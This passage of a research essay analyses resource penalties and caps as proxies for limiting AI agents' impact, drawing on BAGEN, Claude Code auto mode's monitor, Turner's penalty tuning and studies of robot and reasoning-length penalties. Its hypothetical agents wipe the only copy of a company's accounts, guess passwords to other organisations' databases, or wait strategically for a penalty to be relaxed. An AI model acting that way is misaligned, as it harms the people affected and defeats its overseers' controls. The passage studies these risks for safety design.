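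*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often harmless actions are blocked. It tests whether agents can identify when to give up. The researchers recorded five models working without a budget limit on puzzles, information searches, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to every turn and asked the model to estimate the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. They used these answers to calculate what would have happened if a rule had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible".

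The rule would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also have ended some runs that were going to succeed, lowering overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In successful runs, the models wrongly answered "impossible" at 2.2 to 6.6 per cent of turns. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, with 50 false alarms in 2,234 answers, and GPT-5.2 Instant had the highest, with 183 in 2,776.

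These figures show what can be learned from runs recorded without a budget, but they can't replace the missing rate. The rule ends the whole run when failure is forecast, while a resource penalty can remove one resource-heavy action and let the run continue. Lin and colleagues also measured success and resource use without estimating impact separately, so their results can't distinguish a harmless resource-heavy action from a harmful one.

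They found that in all 20 pairings of a model with a type of task, the model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. An agent that underestimates c will also underestimate the penalty λc. It may then take some actions that the paper calculation counts as blocked, including some harmful ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often a restraint quite different from a resource penalty blocks harmless actions. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode uses a second model to decide whether some of its actions may go ahead. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, the full system blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Its first filter, which is instructed to block uncertain cases, would have blocked 8.5 per cent by itself.

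This is good evidence that a company can measure such a rate on real work, but it is no reason to expect 0.4 per cent from a resource penalty. The second model's decision depends on what an action would do, while the penalty depends only on what the action uses. The consequences of a mistake also differ. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, which a resource penalty does not provide. The agent can then try another way, so Anthropic says a typical false alarm leads to one retry.

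Two studies of penalized agents suggest that the losses could sometimes be small. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), researchers trained agents with a penalty of 0.001 or 0.005 per token of written planning. The agents planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that, after enough training, the agents no longer needed to write out their plans. If so, much of the lost planning had little value by then, though gains elsewhere could also have offset some losses.

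In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 the price of each tool call. At a price of 0.05, its score after subtracting the price of its calls was 0.154 higher than when it worked unaided. Some of that gain may come from fixes to how the researchers handled badly formatted replies, because the unaided runs lacked those fixes. The score also rises when the agent drops many useless calls and a few useful ones, so it doesn't show how many useful calls the agent dropped.

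*To Call or Not to Call* found that four of the seven models it tested made redundant tool calls and did worse as a result. An operator who carries out the full procedure may therefore find that a mild penalty mostly blocks useless actions. Neither study of penalized agents can establish this, because neither rated the skipped actions individually.

### How much any penalty on a proxy can achieve

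The raters' table can also help show whether resource use tracks harm closely enough for a penalty on it to be worthwhile. Economists have studied this problem in taxation. A government would like to tax each product by the harm it does to other people, but often it can tax only something it can measure.

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to estimate what a tax on a proxy for harm achieves. Their method plots each product's true harm against the quantity that the government can tax, then fits the straight line that minimizes the squared errors. The line's R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in harm that it accounts for. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the best tax on the proxy achieves, with both benefits measured relative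 to a uniform tax that charges every product the average harm.

The loss from a wrong tax is proportional to the square of the error. A tax that is slightly too high deters a few buyers, each of whom would have gained slightly more than the harm they caused. If the error doubles, the tax deters twice as many buyers and the average loss per buyer also doubles, so the total loss is four times as large. A least-squares line has the smallest total squared error of any straight line, so it is also the best straight-line tax. Under a uniform tax, the squared errors add up to the total variation in harm, and R² is the fraction of that total the line removes.

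The result depends on these conditions:

- The harm from one unit of each product stays the same whatever the tax.
- The amount that people buy changes in a straight line as the tax changes.
- Products with a large tax error are not systematically more or less responsive to their own price.
- Products that are close substitutes do not tend to have similar or opposite tax errors.

The proxy tax must also be allowed an intercept, a fixed amount added to or subtracted from the charge on every product.

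#### Fuel economy and lifetime emissions

Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American fuel-economy rules, which in effect tax a car according to the fuel it uses per mile. A car's lifetime emissions also depend on how many miles it travels before it is scrapped, which the rules don't account for. The economists estimated each model's lifetime fuel use from odometer readings in California's emissions tests. R² was between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on which cars they included and how they grouped and weighted them. They concluded that the rules achieve only a quarter to a third of the gain from a tax that also accounts for a car's lifespan.

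For cars of the 1990 model year, they estimated the gain from the better-informed tax at about $3.5 billion and the gain from the fuel-economy tax at about $0.8 billion, or 24 per cent of that. They then tested the condition about substitutes by assuming that buyers switch mainly between cars of similar durability, fuel economy, price, brand or class. The share stayed between 19 and 27 per cent, so for cars the result still holds when its conditions are violated to some extent.

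A proxy can also work very well. The same rules rely on an old laboratory test whose results differ from those of a newer, more accurate test by amounts that vary from car to car. When the economists treated the new results as the truth, the old ones had an R² above 0.97. Once the government corrects for the old test's average bias, the remaining errors hardly matter. Leaving out a car's lifespan is a much bigger problem, because lifespan varies so much between models. Using resource use as a proxy for an agent's impact looks more like the lifespan problem, since it leaves out what the agent used the resources for.

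#### R² for the six actions

Without the careless email, regressing h on c for the other five actions in the worked example gives an R² of about 0.64. This comes almost entirely from F, which has the highest resource use and the highest impact of the five. Including the email lowers R² to about 0.006 and makes the fitted line slope slightly downward, so the best straight-line tax would pay the agent about five cents for each dollar of resources it used. A penalty can't reward resource use, so it can't capture even that 0.6 per cent of the variation in h.

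These numbers are only an illustration, because agents don't meet most of the conditions. An agent usually either takes an action or skips it, so its behaviour changes abruptly when the charge reaches the blocking threshold. In the five-action example, a uniform tax of $187, the average harm, blocks only the extra checks and leaves a net value of $465, while the ideal tax leaves $1,085. Under the fitted line, the charge for the reservation is about $374, more than the reservation is worth, so the agent skips both it and F, leaving $805. That is 55 per cent of the possible gain over the uniform tax, compared with an R² of 0.64. A plain resource penalty with λ at 0.14 happens to achieve the full gain. With thousands of actions and widely spread thresholds, the abrupt changes would partly average out, and R² would be a better guide.

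The line through the five actions also has an intercept of about −$148, which the objective U = u − λC lacks. With this intercept, the agent would receive $148 for every action before paying 26 cents per dollar of resources. Adding that payment to the objective would reward an agent for splitting its work into many tiny actions.

Harm per action, h, may not stay fixed either. An agent under a resource penalty may still make the reservation but skip reading the cancellation terms, which raises h even though the log records the same action.

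Substitution is probably the most serious problem. A resource penalty is too high for a careful method that uses many resources and too low for a careless one that uses few. The two are often alternative ways to do the same job, so the penalty pushes the agent toward the careless method. In Jacobsen and colleagues' general formula, the true share is lower than R² when close substitutes have opposite errors.

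Random errors in the raters' scores for h have the opposite effect and make R² too low. The measured R² is the true R² multiplied by one minus the share of the ratings' variance that is noise. If a fifth of the variance is noise, a true R² of 0.64 will be measured as about 0.51. The operator can estimate this share from how much two independent raters disagree, then correct R² for it.

No correction can account for a harmful action missing from the sample. The economists studying cars dropped vehicles with recorded mileages above one million, fewer than one in 2,000, to limit the influence of extreme values. For an agent, the extreme value may be the accident the designer most wants to prevent. If the agent sends one careless mass email in every 10,000 actions, a random sample of 200 actions has about a 2 per cent chance of including one, and the other 98 per cent of samples will give a higher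 R². The operator should therefore add known incidents to the table by hand, weighted by how often they happen, and calculate R² with and without them.

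## How strong to make the penalty

The six-action table shows a workable range for λ only because raters had already rated the value and harm of every action. A designer usually has to choose λ before seeing what the agent will propose. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful, and if it is too low, the agent may do something terrible.

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) devised a way to choose the penalty's strength for an agent with measurable impact. It requires only rough estimates of four numbers, but it works only if catastrophes have more impact than reasonable plans. When the penalty is on resource use instead, the equivalent condition often fails, because catastrophes often don't use more resources than reasonable plans.

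### Starting strict and relaxing slowly

Turner's agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

u − I/R

where u is the task score, I is the plan's impact and R is an allowance that the designer sets. (Armstrong and Levinstein use the same letter for impact itself.) Dividing by R is the same as multiplying by 1/R, so λ = 1/R, and a larger allowance means a weaker penalty. For the moment, λ multiplies true impact and not resource use.

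He explains the trade-off with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. λ is what an hour of your time is worth. If λ is just below $20, it is best to mow the lawn, but above $20 it is better to stay at home.

A plan's blocking threshold depends on the alternatives. The newspaper route pays $11.25 an hour, so if your time is worth exactly that, the route leaves you no better off than staying at home, while mowing leaves you $8.75 ahead. The route pays $25 more than mowing but takes three more hours, so it is the best choice only when an hour of your time is worth less than $8.33. The garden is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same hour.

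Turner proves that the same pattern holds in general. At a very high λ, the agent picks the highest-scoring of the plans with the least impact, which usually means doing nothing. As λ falls, the agent moves through a series of plans, each with a higher score and a higher impact than the last, and it never returns to a plan it has left. Each move also adds less score per unit of added impact than the previous one. When λ is close to zero, the agent picks the plan with the highest score, whatever its impact.

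The designer should start with a very high penalty weight λ, lower it a little at a time, and stop at the first plan that does the job well enough.

#### The buffer

This is safe only if the agent reaches a reasonable plan well before a catastrophic one. Turner measures the safety margin with a buffer, α. Once the agent has reached a reasonable plan, the designer would have to divide λ by at least 1 + α before the agent could choose a catastrophic one. With a buffer of 2, λ would have to fall to a third of its value.

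If scores run from 0 to 1, the following condition guarantees a buffer of α:

I_cat / I_ok ≥ (1 + α) / (u_best − u_worst)

I_cat is the lowest impact of any catastrophe, and I_ok is the highest impact of any reasonable plan, excluding plans that are no better than a lower-impact alternative. The other two numbers are the scores of the best and worst reasonable plans. In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the scores differ by 0.3. The condition becomes 10 ≥ (1 + α)/0.3, so α can be at most 2.

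Suppose reasonable plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1, while catastrophes have an impact of at least 10. Any plan that isn't good enough scores below 0.4. The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than any of those and loses at most λ to the penalty, so the agent prefers it by the time λ has fallen to 0.3. A catastrophe scores at most 1 and loses at least 10λ, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ is below 0.1. The designer can stop lowering λ anywhere between 0.3 and 0.1.

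The condition is cautious, because a catastrophic plan has to score higher than the reasonable plans as well as inaction. When Turner allows for this and assumes the worst reasonable plan scores 0.4, the guaranteed buffer rises to 4.5. He thinks even 2 is probably more than anyone needs.

#### Where to start and how fast to go

An agent's buffer is only a ratio, so it doesn't show whether a given impact allowance, R, is strict. Turner illustrates this with a puzzle about a team that has proved its agent has a buffer of 1. The team plans to start with R = 1, but one unit of impact might be a bent paperclip or a war. Turner suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time.

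Instead of adding one paperclip at a time, the designer could halve λ at each step. With a buffer of 2, halving would not jump over the safe range, because the range covers a factor of three. If the starting value were a million times too strict, halving would take about 20 steps, while adding one paperclip at a time would take about a million.

A critic of Turner's earlier work on impact raised a different problem. If the agent knows that people will keep relaxing the penalty while it does nothing, it may wait until the penalty is weak enough to allow what it really wants. By the time the designer sees a first plan, the penalty would already be far too weak. This matters for an agent whose goal extends over months, but an agent that is scored only on one morning's deliveries gains nothing by waiting.

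### When the penalty is on resources

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on its servers. The careful plan is to find out who uses each file and move the unused ones into storage, which takes 100 units of resources. The catastrophic plan takes 10 units, but it wipes the oldest drives, which hold the only copy of the company's accounts.

If the designer replaces impact with resource use in Turner's condition, the left side is 10/100, or 0.1. The right side is above 1 for any positive buffer, because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. So the condition fails no matter how well the careful plan scores.

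Failing the condition only removes the guarantee, so it's worth working out what the agent would do. Say the careful plan scores 0.8 and wiping the drives scores 0.7, since it frees nearly as much space. As the designer relaxes λ from a strict value, the agent does nothing until λ reaches 0.07, and then it wipes the drives. The careful plan becomes the best choice only when

0.8 − 100λ > 0.7 − 10λ

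which means that λ is below about 0.0011. The designer would never get that far, because the accounts would be gone. If wiping the drives scored 0.8 or more, the agent wouldn't choose the careful plan at any λ.

The careful plan could rank first only if the catastrophe scored less than a tenth as much. This helps little, because the catastrophes the designer has to worry about are the ones that accomplish the task.

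Making the penalty stronger doesn't help either. It can cause a disaster, though people often assume it is at worst wasteful. At λ = 0.001, the agent chooses the careful plan, which totals 0.7, over wiping the drives, which totals 0.69. Doubling λ to 0.002 lowers the totals to 0.6 and 0.68, so the agent wipes the drives.

The designer could read each plan before the agent carries it out, reject the one that wipes the drives, and keep lowering λ. That would work, but all of the protection would come from the designer reading the plans.

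Turner's method still applies when the harm consists of using resources. In the case of a runaway cloud bill, resource use is nearly the same as the impact. Suppose reasonable jobs cost up to $50, anything above $5,000 would count as a catastrophe, and the scores of reasonable jobs differ by 0.3. The ratio of the two costs is then 100, which guarantees a buffer of 29. A designer can therefore set a penalty against runaway bills with some confidence, but that penalty doesn't protect against deleted files.

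### A penalty compared with a hard cap

A hard cap is often a better tool than a penalty, and a small example shows why. A charity wants an agent to find the missing telephone numbers of 1,000 donors, and the score is the share it finds. The agent has four plans:

- It can do nothing, which scores 0 and uses no resources.
- The modest plan, a search of the charity's own records, scores 0.5 and uses 10 units.
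- The thorough plan, which adds public directories to that search, scores 0.6 and uses 50 units.
- The reckless plan, which involves guessing passwords to other organisations' databases, scores 0.9 and uses 60 units.

Each plan's total after the penalty is its score minus λ times its resource use:

| λ | Nothing | Modest | Thorough | Reckless | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0 | −0.10 | −2.40 | −2.70 | Nothing |
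| 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.30 | Modest |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Modest |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Reckless |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.84 | Reckless |

Above λ = 0.05, the agent does nothing. Between 0.008 and 0.05 it picks the modest plan, and below 0.008 it picks the reckless one.

The thorough plan doesn't win at any λ. It beats the modest plan only if λ is below 0.0025, because it uses 40 more units to find an extra 0.1 of the numbers. It beats the reckless plan only if λ is above 0.03, because its only advantage is using 10 fewer units.

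On a graph of score against resource use, a penalty can only select a plan that lies on or above every straight line joining two of the others. The line from the modest plan to the reckless plan reaches 0.82 at 50 units, where the thorough plan scores only 0.6, so no penalty can select the thorough plan.

With a hard cap of 50 units and no penalty, the agent picks the highest-scoring plan within the cap, which is the thorough plan. More generally, Turner proves that if the agent would choose a plan under some penalty, it would also choose that plan under some cap. The reverse is not true, because some plans have, in his terms, too much penalty for not enough score.

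A penalty of 0.02 per unit restricts an agent more than a cap of 50 units does. Both keep the agent from using more than 50 units, since no score is above 1 and 1/0.02 = 50. But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to use fewer than 50, so it stops at the modest plan and finds 100 fewer numbers. A designer who is mainly worried that the agent might use far too much gains nothing in return for those missing numbers.

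The cap has to be fairly accurate, though. The agent picks the thorough plan under any cap from 50 to just under 60, but at 60 it starts guessing passwords. If the charity is happy with half the numbers, it has more room for error, because the agent picks the modest plan under any cap from 10 to just under 50 and with any λ between 0.008 and 0.05.

Turner generally prefers penalties because they tend to delay catastrophes. Suppose the plan that scores 0.6 for 50 units involved guessing passwords, and the plan that scores 0.9 for 60 units used a directory the charity had paid to search. As the designer relaxed a penalty, the agent would switch directly from the modest plan to the paid directory. Slowly raising a cap instead would make more plans possible, including bad ones, and the agent would guess passwords as soon as the cap reached 50.

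One of Turner's readers preferred a cap for a different reason. He imagined a plan with an enormous impact but a score so high that it would outweigh any penalty. Turner replied that his scores run only from 0 to 1. That is correct, but it means that a penalty's safety depends on the bound on the score, while a cap works without one.

Neither tool protects the company's accounts. Wiping the drives takes 10 units, so any cap high enough to allow the careful plan also allows wiping the drives. With a cap of 100, the agent would choose whichever scored higher. The cap at least doesn't reward the agent for choosing the quicker method.

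A penalty has an advantage over a cap when some tasks matter much more than others. Suppose a robot can reach its destination sooner by kicking over a bucket, and the spilled contents can't be recovered. The robot should go around the bucket on an ordinary errand but kick it over on the way to a fire. A cap strict enough for the errand would stop the robot from reaching the fire in time. With a penalty, the designer can lower the penalty weight λ for the fire.

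λ shouldn't be the same for every task. A perfect result scores 1 whether the charity needs the numbers for a newsletter or for a warning to donors that their bank details have leaked, so with the same λ the agent will work no harder on the warning.

### How much over-restriction to accept

The argument for a strict penalty is that blocking a harmless action usually does far less damage than a catastrophe. Suppose a strict penalty costs a firm £200 of useful work a day, and a catastrophe would cost it £2 million. The penalty is worth having if it lowers the daily chance of a catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. If the firm notices that the penalty is too strict, it can lower λ the next day, but it may never recover from a catastrophe.

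This arithmetic doesn't support a stricter penalty for the server company, where raising λ can make a catastrophe more likely.

A designer should therefore ask which harmful plans a higher λ would stop. There is a good case for a strict penalty to prevent runaway cloud bills. But a careless mass email uses only $5 of resources, so a higher λ would do almost nothing to prevent it, and the firm would still lose its £200 a day.

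#### The risk that people drop the penalty

The argument against a strict penalty is that people loosen or abandon a restriction that gets in their way too much. Turner expects that even an ideal low-impact agent built on his own approach would be uncompetitive at many tasks, though it might compete at putting apples on plates, construction work or perhaps answering questions. He agrees that this gives people a reason to be less careful about how much impact they allow. One reader gave the example of an agent that invents a better solar cell. The invention would make its owner richer and more powerful, so a strict penalty might block it, and the owner might then switch to an agent without a penalty.

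Starting with a strict penalty has drawbacks. Turner lists extra computing, time to build the system, and longer training if the designer begins with a tiny allowance and raises it slowly. He also notes that one developer's caution doesn't protect anyone from a competitor who sets the allowance too high or discards the measure.

The possibility that a firm will remove the penalty could change which strength is best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a moderate penalty would prevent 60 per cent of accidents and the firm has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it. A strict penalty would prevent 80 per cent, but the firm has only a 50 per cent chance of keeping it. On average, the moderate penalty prevents 54 per cent of accidents and the strict one 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real chances, and they probably vary a lot between firms, but a designer who ignores them is assuming that the firm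 will keep the penalty however many harmless actions it blocks.

A firm already has a commercial reason to discourage waste, so the part of a resource penalty most at risk of being cut is whatever λ adds beyond the ordinary cost of the resources. That extra penalty, added for safety, makes the agent turn down work that would have covered its costs, and a manager under pressure will notice that first.

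Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a more basic objection to relying on low impact. He wants AI systems to help people design and enforce agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI systems. He expects things to go wrong gradually, as the world changes faster than people can follow, and he doubts that the bad outcomes would involve more impact than the help he wants. If he is right, no penalty strength would prevent the bad outcomes and still allow the help. Turner replies that limiting each agent's impact could at least slow the change, and might make it possible to build systems that safely answer technical questions.

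#### A penalty that permits only inaction

A designer can't decide how strong to make the penalty by listing safety requirements and checking that the penalty meets them. Turner once drew up a list that required a good impact measure, among other things, to work with any goal, make no reference to human values, penalize larger and less reversible changes more, and leave the agent safe to switch off. He has since stopped using the list to grade measures.

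Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered it with a deliberately useless penalty. In his example, the task score is never above 1, doing nothing scores 0, and the penalty subtracts 2 from every other course of action. The agent will provably do nothing, because anything else scores at most −1. Shah argued that this penalty meets every requirement on the list except the one that the measure should express a natural, clearly defined concept. He admitted that it doesn't really penalize larger changes more, but he counted that requirement as met because the agent never makes any change.

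Turner answered that the penalty fails his list of requirements, as Shah had conceded, and that nobody had yet found a goal that Turner's own measure made impossible to pursue. But the one requirement the penalty clearly fails is a matter of taste, and Shah's underlying complaint was that nothing on the list required the agent to be useful. Turner later came to think that Shah's three requirements were about right: a measure should be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Shah expects the first two to conflict strongly with the third.

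An ordinary resource penalty can turn into Shah's penalty by accident. If the smallest useful action uses 10 units and λ is above 0.1, the penalty for every useful action exceeds the highest possible score. The agent will then pass any test that measures only harm.

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, largely agrees with Shah. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described someone steering a hurricane into an important city and asked what makes that a side effect worth preventing, apart from the fact that people care about it. Krakovna said that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value.

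Choosing λ also takes judgment. A meter can record that a plan used 50 units, but somebody has to decide whether finding another 100 telephone numbers justifies using them. Before choosing a penalty strength, the designer should write down some tasks that the agent must still complete, including a few that really need a lot of resources, and run them at each candidate λ. If the charity needs 600 of its 1,000 numbers, the only values of λ in the table that pass this test are those at which the agent guesses passwords, so the charity would know to use a cap.

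## What penalised systems stop doing

The best evidence on how a resource penalty changes a trained system is indirect. It comes from robots and language models, whose engineers added penalties to save power or shorten answers, not to limit impact. Their results show how much useful work a system loses as the penalty grows, but not how many of the lost actions were harmless, because the engineers didn't estimate h.

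A penalty can also stop a system that learns by trial and error from ever acquiring a skill, because such a system repeats whatever has scored well so far. The delivery firm's route planner didn't have this problem because it compares finished plans.

### Robots that stand still

Engineers often train walking robots in simulation. The robot tries out movements, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A typical score rises when the robot moves at the commanded speed and falls as it uses more energy.

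Standing still uses close to the least energy a robot can use without falling over, because the motors only have to hold up the body. A robot that is just starting to learn to walk also has little to gain from moving, since its first attempts use a lot of energy and end in a fall. The value v of trying to walk is near zero until the robot is fairly good at it, so the blocking threshold, v/c, is near zero too.

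Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) saw this happen with a four-legged robot in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. Apart from energy, their scoring rule gives 0 to a robot that stands still and 7.5 per time step to one that walks at exactly the slowest target speed. A robot that thrashes on the spot scores below zero. The robot learned to stand still about 500 rounds into a 15,000-round training run, and then began to walk.

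Without the energy penalty, the simulated robots tapped their feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors. With it, the robot used 30.7 units of energy per metre walked, compared with 87.0 for a conventional controller at almost the same speed. Standing still early in training is therefore not a problem if the robot later starts walking.

#### How much a stronger penalty costs

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weight on power loss and tested each resulting controller for five simulated seconds at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second:

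| Penalty weight | Power used (watts) | Average speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

They favoured penalty weights of 3 to 4, which save more than 30 per cent of the power. They describe tracking at these weights as slightly less accurate, but the error is nearly double that without the penalty.

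The first watts saved add the least error. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 saves 4 watts and adds 0.013 to the error. Raising it from 4 to 10 saves 2.5 watts and adds 0.053, about six times as much error per watt saved. The error varied a lot within each test, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the pattern is consistent with a mild penalty mostly reducing wasted power and a strong one impairing the walking.

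Aractingi and colleagues report that training fails above a penalty weight of 10, but their results include a controller trained at 20. A motionless robot would have missed the commanded speed by 1.5 metres per second. The robot using this controller missed by less, so it was still moving, and they seem to use "fails" to mean that it moved badly.

They did find robots standing still, but for a different reason. Their score also penalizes slipping feet, a tilted body and jerky movements, and a robot can avoid most of these penalties by not moving. A motionless robot also still collects about 37 per cent of the reward for matching a commanded speed of 1 metre per second.

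To fix this, they multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rises slowly from zero to one, so that the robot first learns to walk in any way it can and then learns to walk well. Robots trained with the full penalties from the start kept the penalties low but followed the commanded speed poorly, and their results varied more between training runs.

#### A robot that climbs less

A more recent experiment shows that this fix has limits. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot that balances on two wheels and has two propellers to help it over steps. The propellers use far more power than the wheels, but with them off, the robot never climbed a 6-centimetre step.

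Li and colleagues first trained the robot to climb with no energy penalty, then continued training five copies of it, each with a different penalty weight. With a weight of 0, the robot cleared a 6-centimetre step in 52.6 per cent of attempts. The rate was 39.8 per cent at a weight of 4 and about the same at 6. At 8 it fell to 11.8 per cent, and in most attempts the robot did not get over any step. The robot could climb before the penalty was added, so a strong penalty can also remove a skill that a system has learned.

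In attempts where the robot climbed exactly one step, average energy use fell from 740 joules with no penalty to 505 at a weight of 8, which would look like the best choice on energy alone. Li and colleagues compare only attempts with the same number of steps climbed, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise appear efficient. This comparison still leaves out attempts in which the robot climbed nothing, so the energy figure means little without the success rate.

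They trained each copy only once, so another set of runs might put the collapse at a different weight. But other engineers also find these weights hard to set. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, say that when a single controller learns to walk and save energy together, the result is highly sensitive to reward design. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, warn that conflicting reward terms can stop training from settling on a working gait. They note that designers often protect the main task by keeping energy penalties too mild to have much effect.

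Huang and colleagues instead set a limit on energy use and let the training process adjust the penalty strength, λ, to meet it. Their small humanoid robot used 2.3 times less energy than one trained with an ordinary energy penalty and still walked steadily. Some of the seemingly unavoidable trade-off between energy use and usefulness may therefore come from a badly chosen λ.

### Reasoning models that answer too soon

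A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought, a stretch of working text, before it answers. The text is often longer than it needs to be, and someone has to pay for every token. Developers therefore train some models with a length penalty. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, examine the simplest kind, in which the reward for an answer is

1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct

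0, if it is wrong

Length is the number of tokens, and γ (gamma) has the same role as λ. Suppose γ is 0.0001. A correct answer scores 0.8 at 2,000 tokens, 0.4 at 6,000 and 0 at 10,000. Any longer correct answer scores worse than a wrong one. Before this training, one model in the study averaged over 12,000 tokens on hard competition problems, so with this γ it would often have scored higher by guessing.

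#### Two faults in the plain penalty

Peng and colleagues blame the plain penalty's poor results on two faults. The first comes from the way training compares answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If n of the G answers are correct and the correct ones have an average length of L, a correct answer beats the group average by

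(1 − n/G) − γ × (length − (n/G) × L)

If n of G answers are correct and those n average L tokens, training compares a correct answer's length with (n/G) × L, but it should compare it with L. For example, when two of eight answers are correct and those two average 4,000 tokens, the comparison length is only 1,000. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens is then treated as 3,000 tokens too long. With a penalty of γ = 0.0001 per extra token, its margin over the average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.45.

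The second fault is that γ is the same for every question. Hard problems usually need more steps, so the penalty is largest for the answers that most need to be long. A γ small enough for those problems does little to reduce padding on easy ones.

Their remedy compares the length of each correct answer only with other correct answers to the same question. It also multiplies the length penalty by the share of answers that are correct. If two of eight are correct, the penalty is a quarter of its full strength.

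The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on four mathematics tests in rough order of difficulty. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Test | Before training | Trained with no length penalty | Plain length penalty | Peng and colleagues' remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 81.2 (1,683) | 85.1 (1,921) | 76.1 (421) | 85.0 (1,211) |
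| MATH500 | 85.0 (4,662) | 86.1 (4,166) | 84.3 (3,069) | 86.2 (3,248) |
| AMC23 (competition) | 71.8 (7,945) | 76.1 (6,953) | 74.5 (5,336) | 76.3 (5,556) |
| AIME25 (hard competition) | 21.9 (12,158) | 25.0 (11,202) | 23.3 (10,160) | 26.5 (9,616) |

Someone who compared the model only with its earlier self would think that the plain penalty had helped on AIME25, where accuracy rose from 21.9 to 23.3 per cent. But training with no length penalty raised it to 25.0, so the penalty probably cost the model part of what it would have learned. (The two runs used slightly different training algorithms, so the comparison is a rough one.)

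The largest loss was on GSM8K, the easiest test, where the plain penalty left accuracy nine points below training without it. This does not fit well with the idea that length penalties mainly hurt hard problems. A second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, fell from 86.9 per cent before training to 77.2 per cent after, while its average answer shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. The training questions all came from competitions, which may explain the loss, since a model that became too brief on school problems got no feedback about it.

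Peng and colleagues also tested their remedy with one part removed at a time. Without the adjustment for difficulty, accuracy on AIME25 fell from 26.5 to 21.9 per cent, the same as before training, while MATH500 hardly changed. This is good evidence for the second fault, but the evidence for the first is weaker. When they went back to comparing correct answers with the whole group, AIME25 accuracy fell only to 25.4 per cent, and the answers became longer. If the main problem were that correct answers were penalised too heavily for their length, this change should have made them shorter.

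On DeepScaleR, the remedy cut average length by about a third, but accuracy also fell, from 90.1 to 88.8 per cent on MATH500 and from 31.1 to 29.8 per cent on AIME25. All of these tests have answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether the remedy would work for tasks such as creative writing.

### When shorter answers lose little

Other researchers have cut much more text with less damage. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that some tokens in a chain of thought matter far more than others. They treat the stretches where the model assigned the highest probability to its tokens as the core of the reasoning. When a correct answer runs over a length limit, training discourages the text outside that core.

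They tried two versions of the method on five small models and report answers 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter with "essentially no accuracy loss". In the best case, Qwen-8B's score across four mathematics tests rose from 61.9 to 68.3 per cent while it used 2,313 tokens per answer instead of 6,252. The savings also carried over to subjects outside the training. On tests that included science and law, one version of Qwen-4B used less than a quarter of the tokens and scored a point higher, so most of the text it left out must have been unnecessary.

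"Essentially no accuracy loss" is a generous summary, though. Average accuracy rose in five of the ten combinations of model and version and fell in the other five, in three of them by more than three points. One version of the smallest model, Qwen-0.6B, dropped from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent on the AIME problems. That is a fall from five correct answers to two out of only 30, but AIME is the hardest test, where one would look for blocked work.

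Some of the gains also depend on a hard cap. The researchers cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens, and Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 on AIME before training, so it must often have reached the limit. DeepScaleR scored 31.1 per cent on the same test in Peng and colleagues' study, which had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and 26.7 per cent with the lower limit. A model that learns to write shorter answers finishes more of them under a tight cap, and that gain would shrink if the cap were looser.

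Harsher methods do much worse. Zeng, Hua and colleagues tested two that cut a model's reasoning short, or skip it, when the model is used, without changing its training. Qwen-0.6B's average accuracy fell from 40.7 per cent to 16.0 with one method and 10.3 with the other. With the first, the model still solved half of the MATH problems but none in two harder sets. These methods aren't resource penalties, but they show how blocking a model's work can affect its test results.

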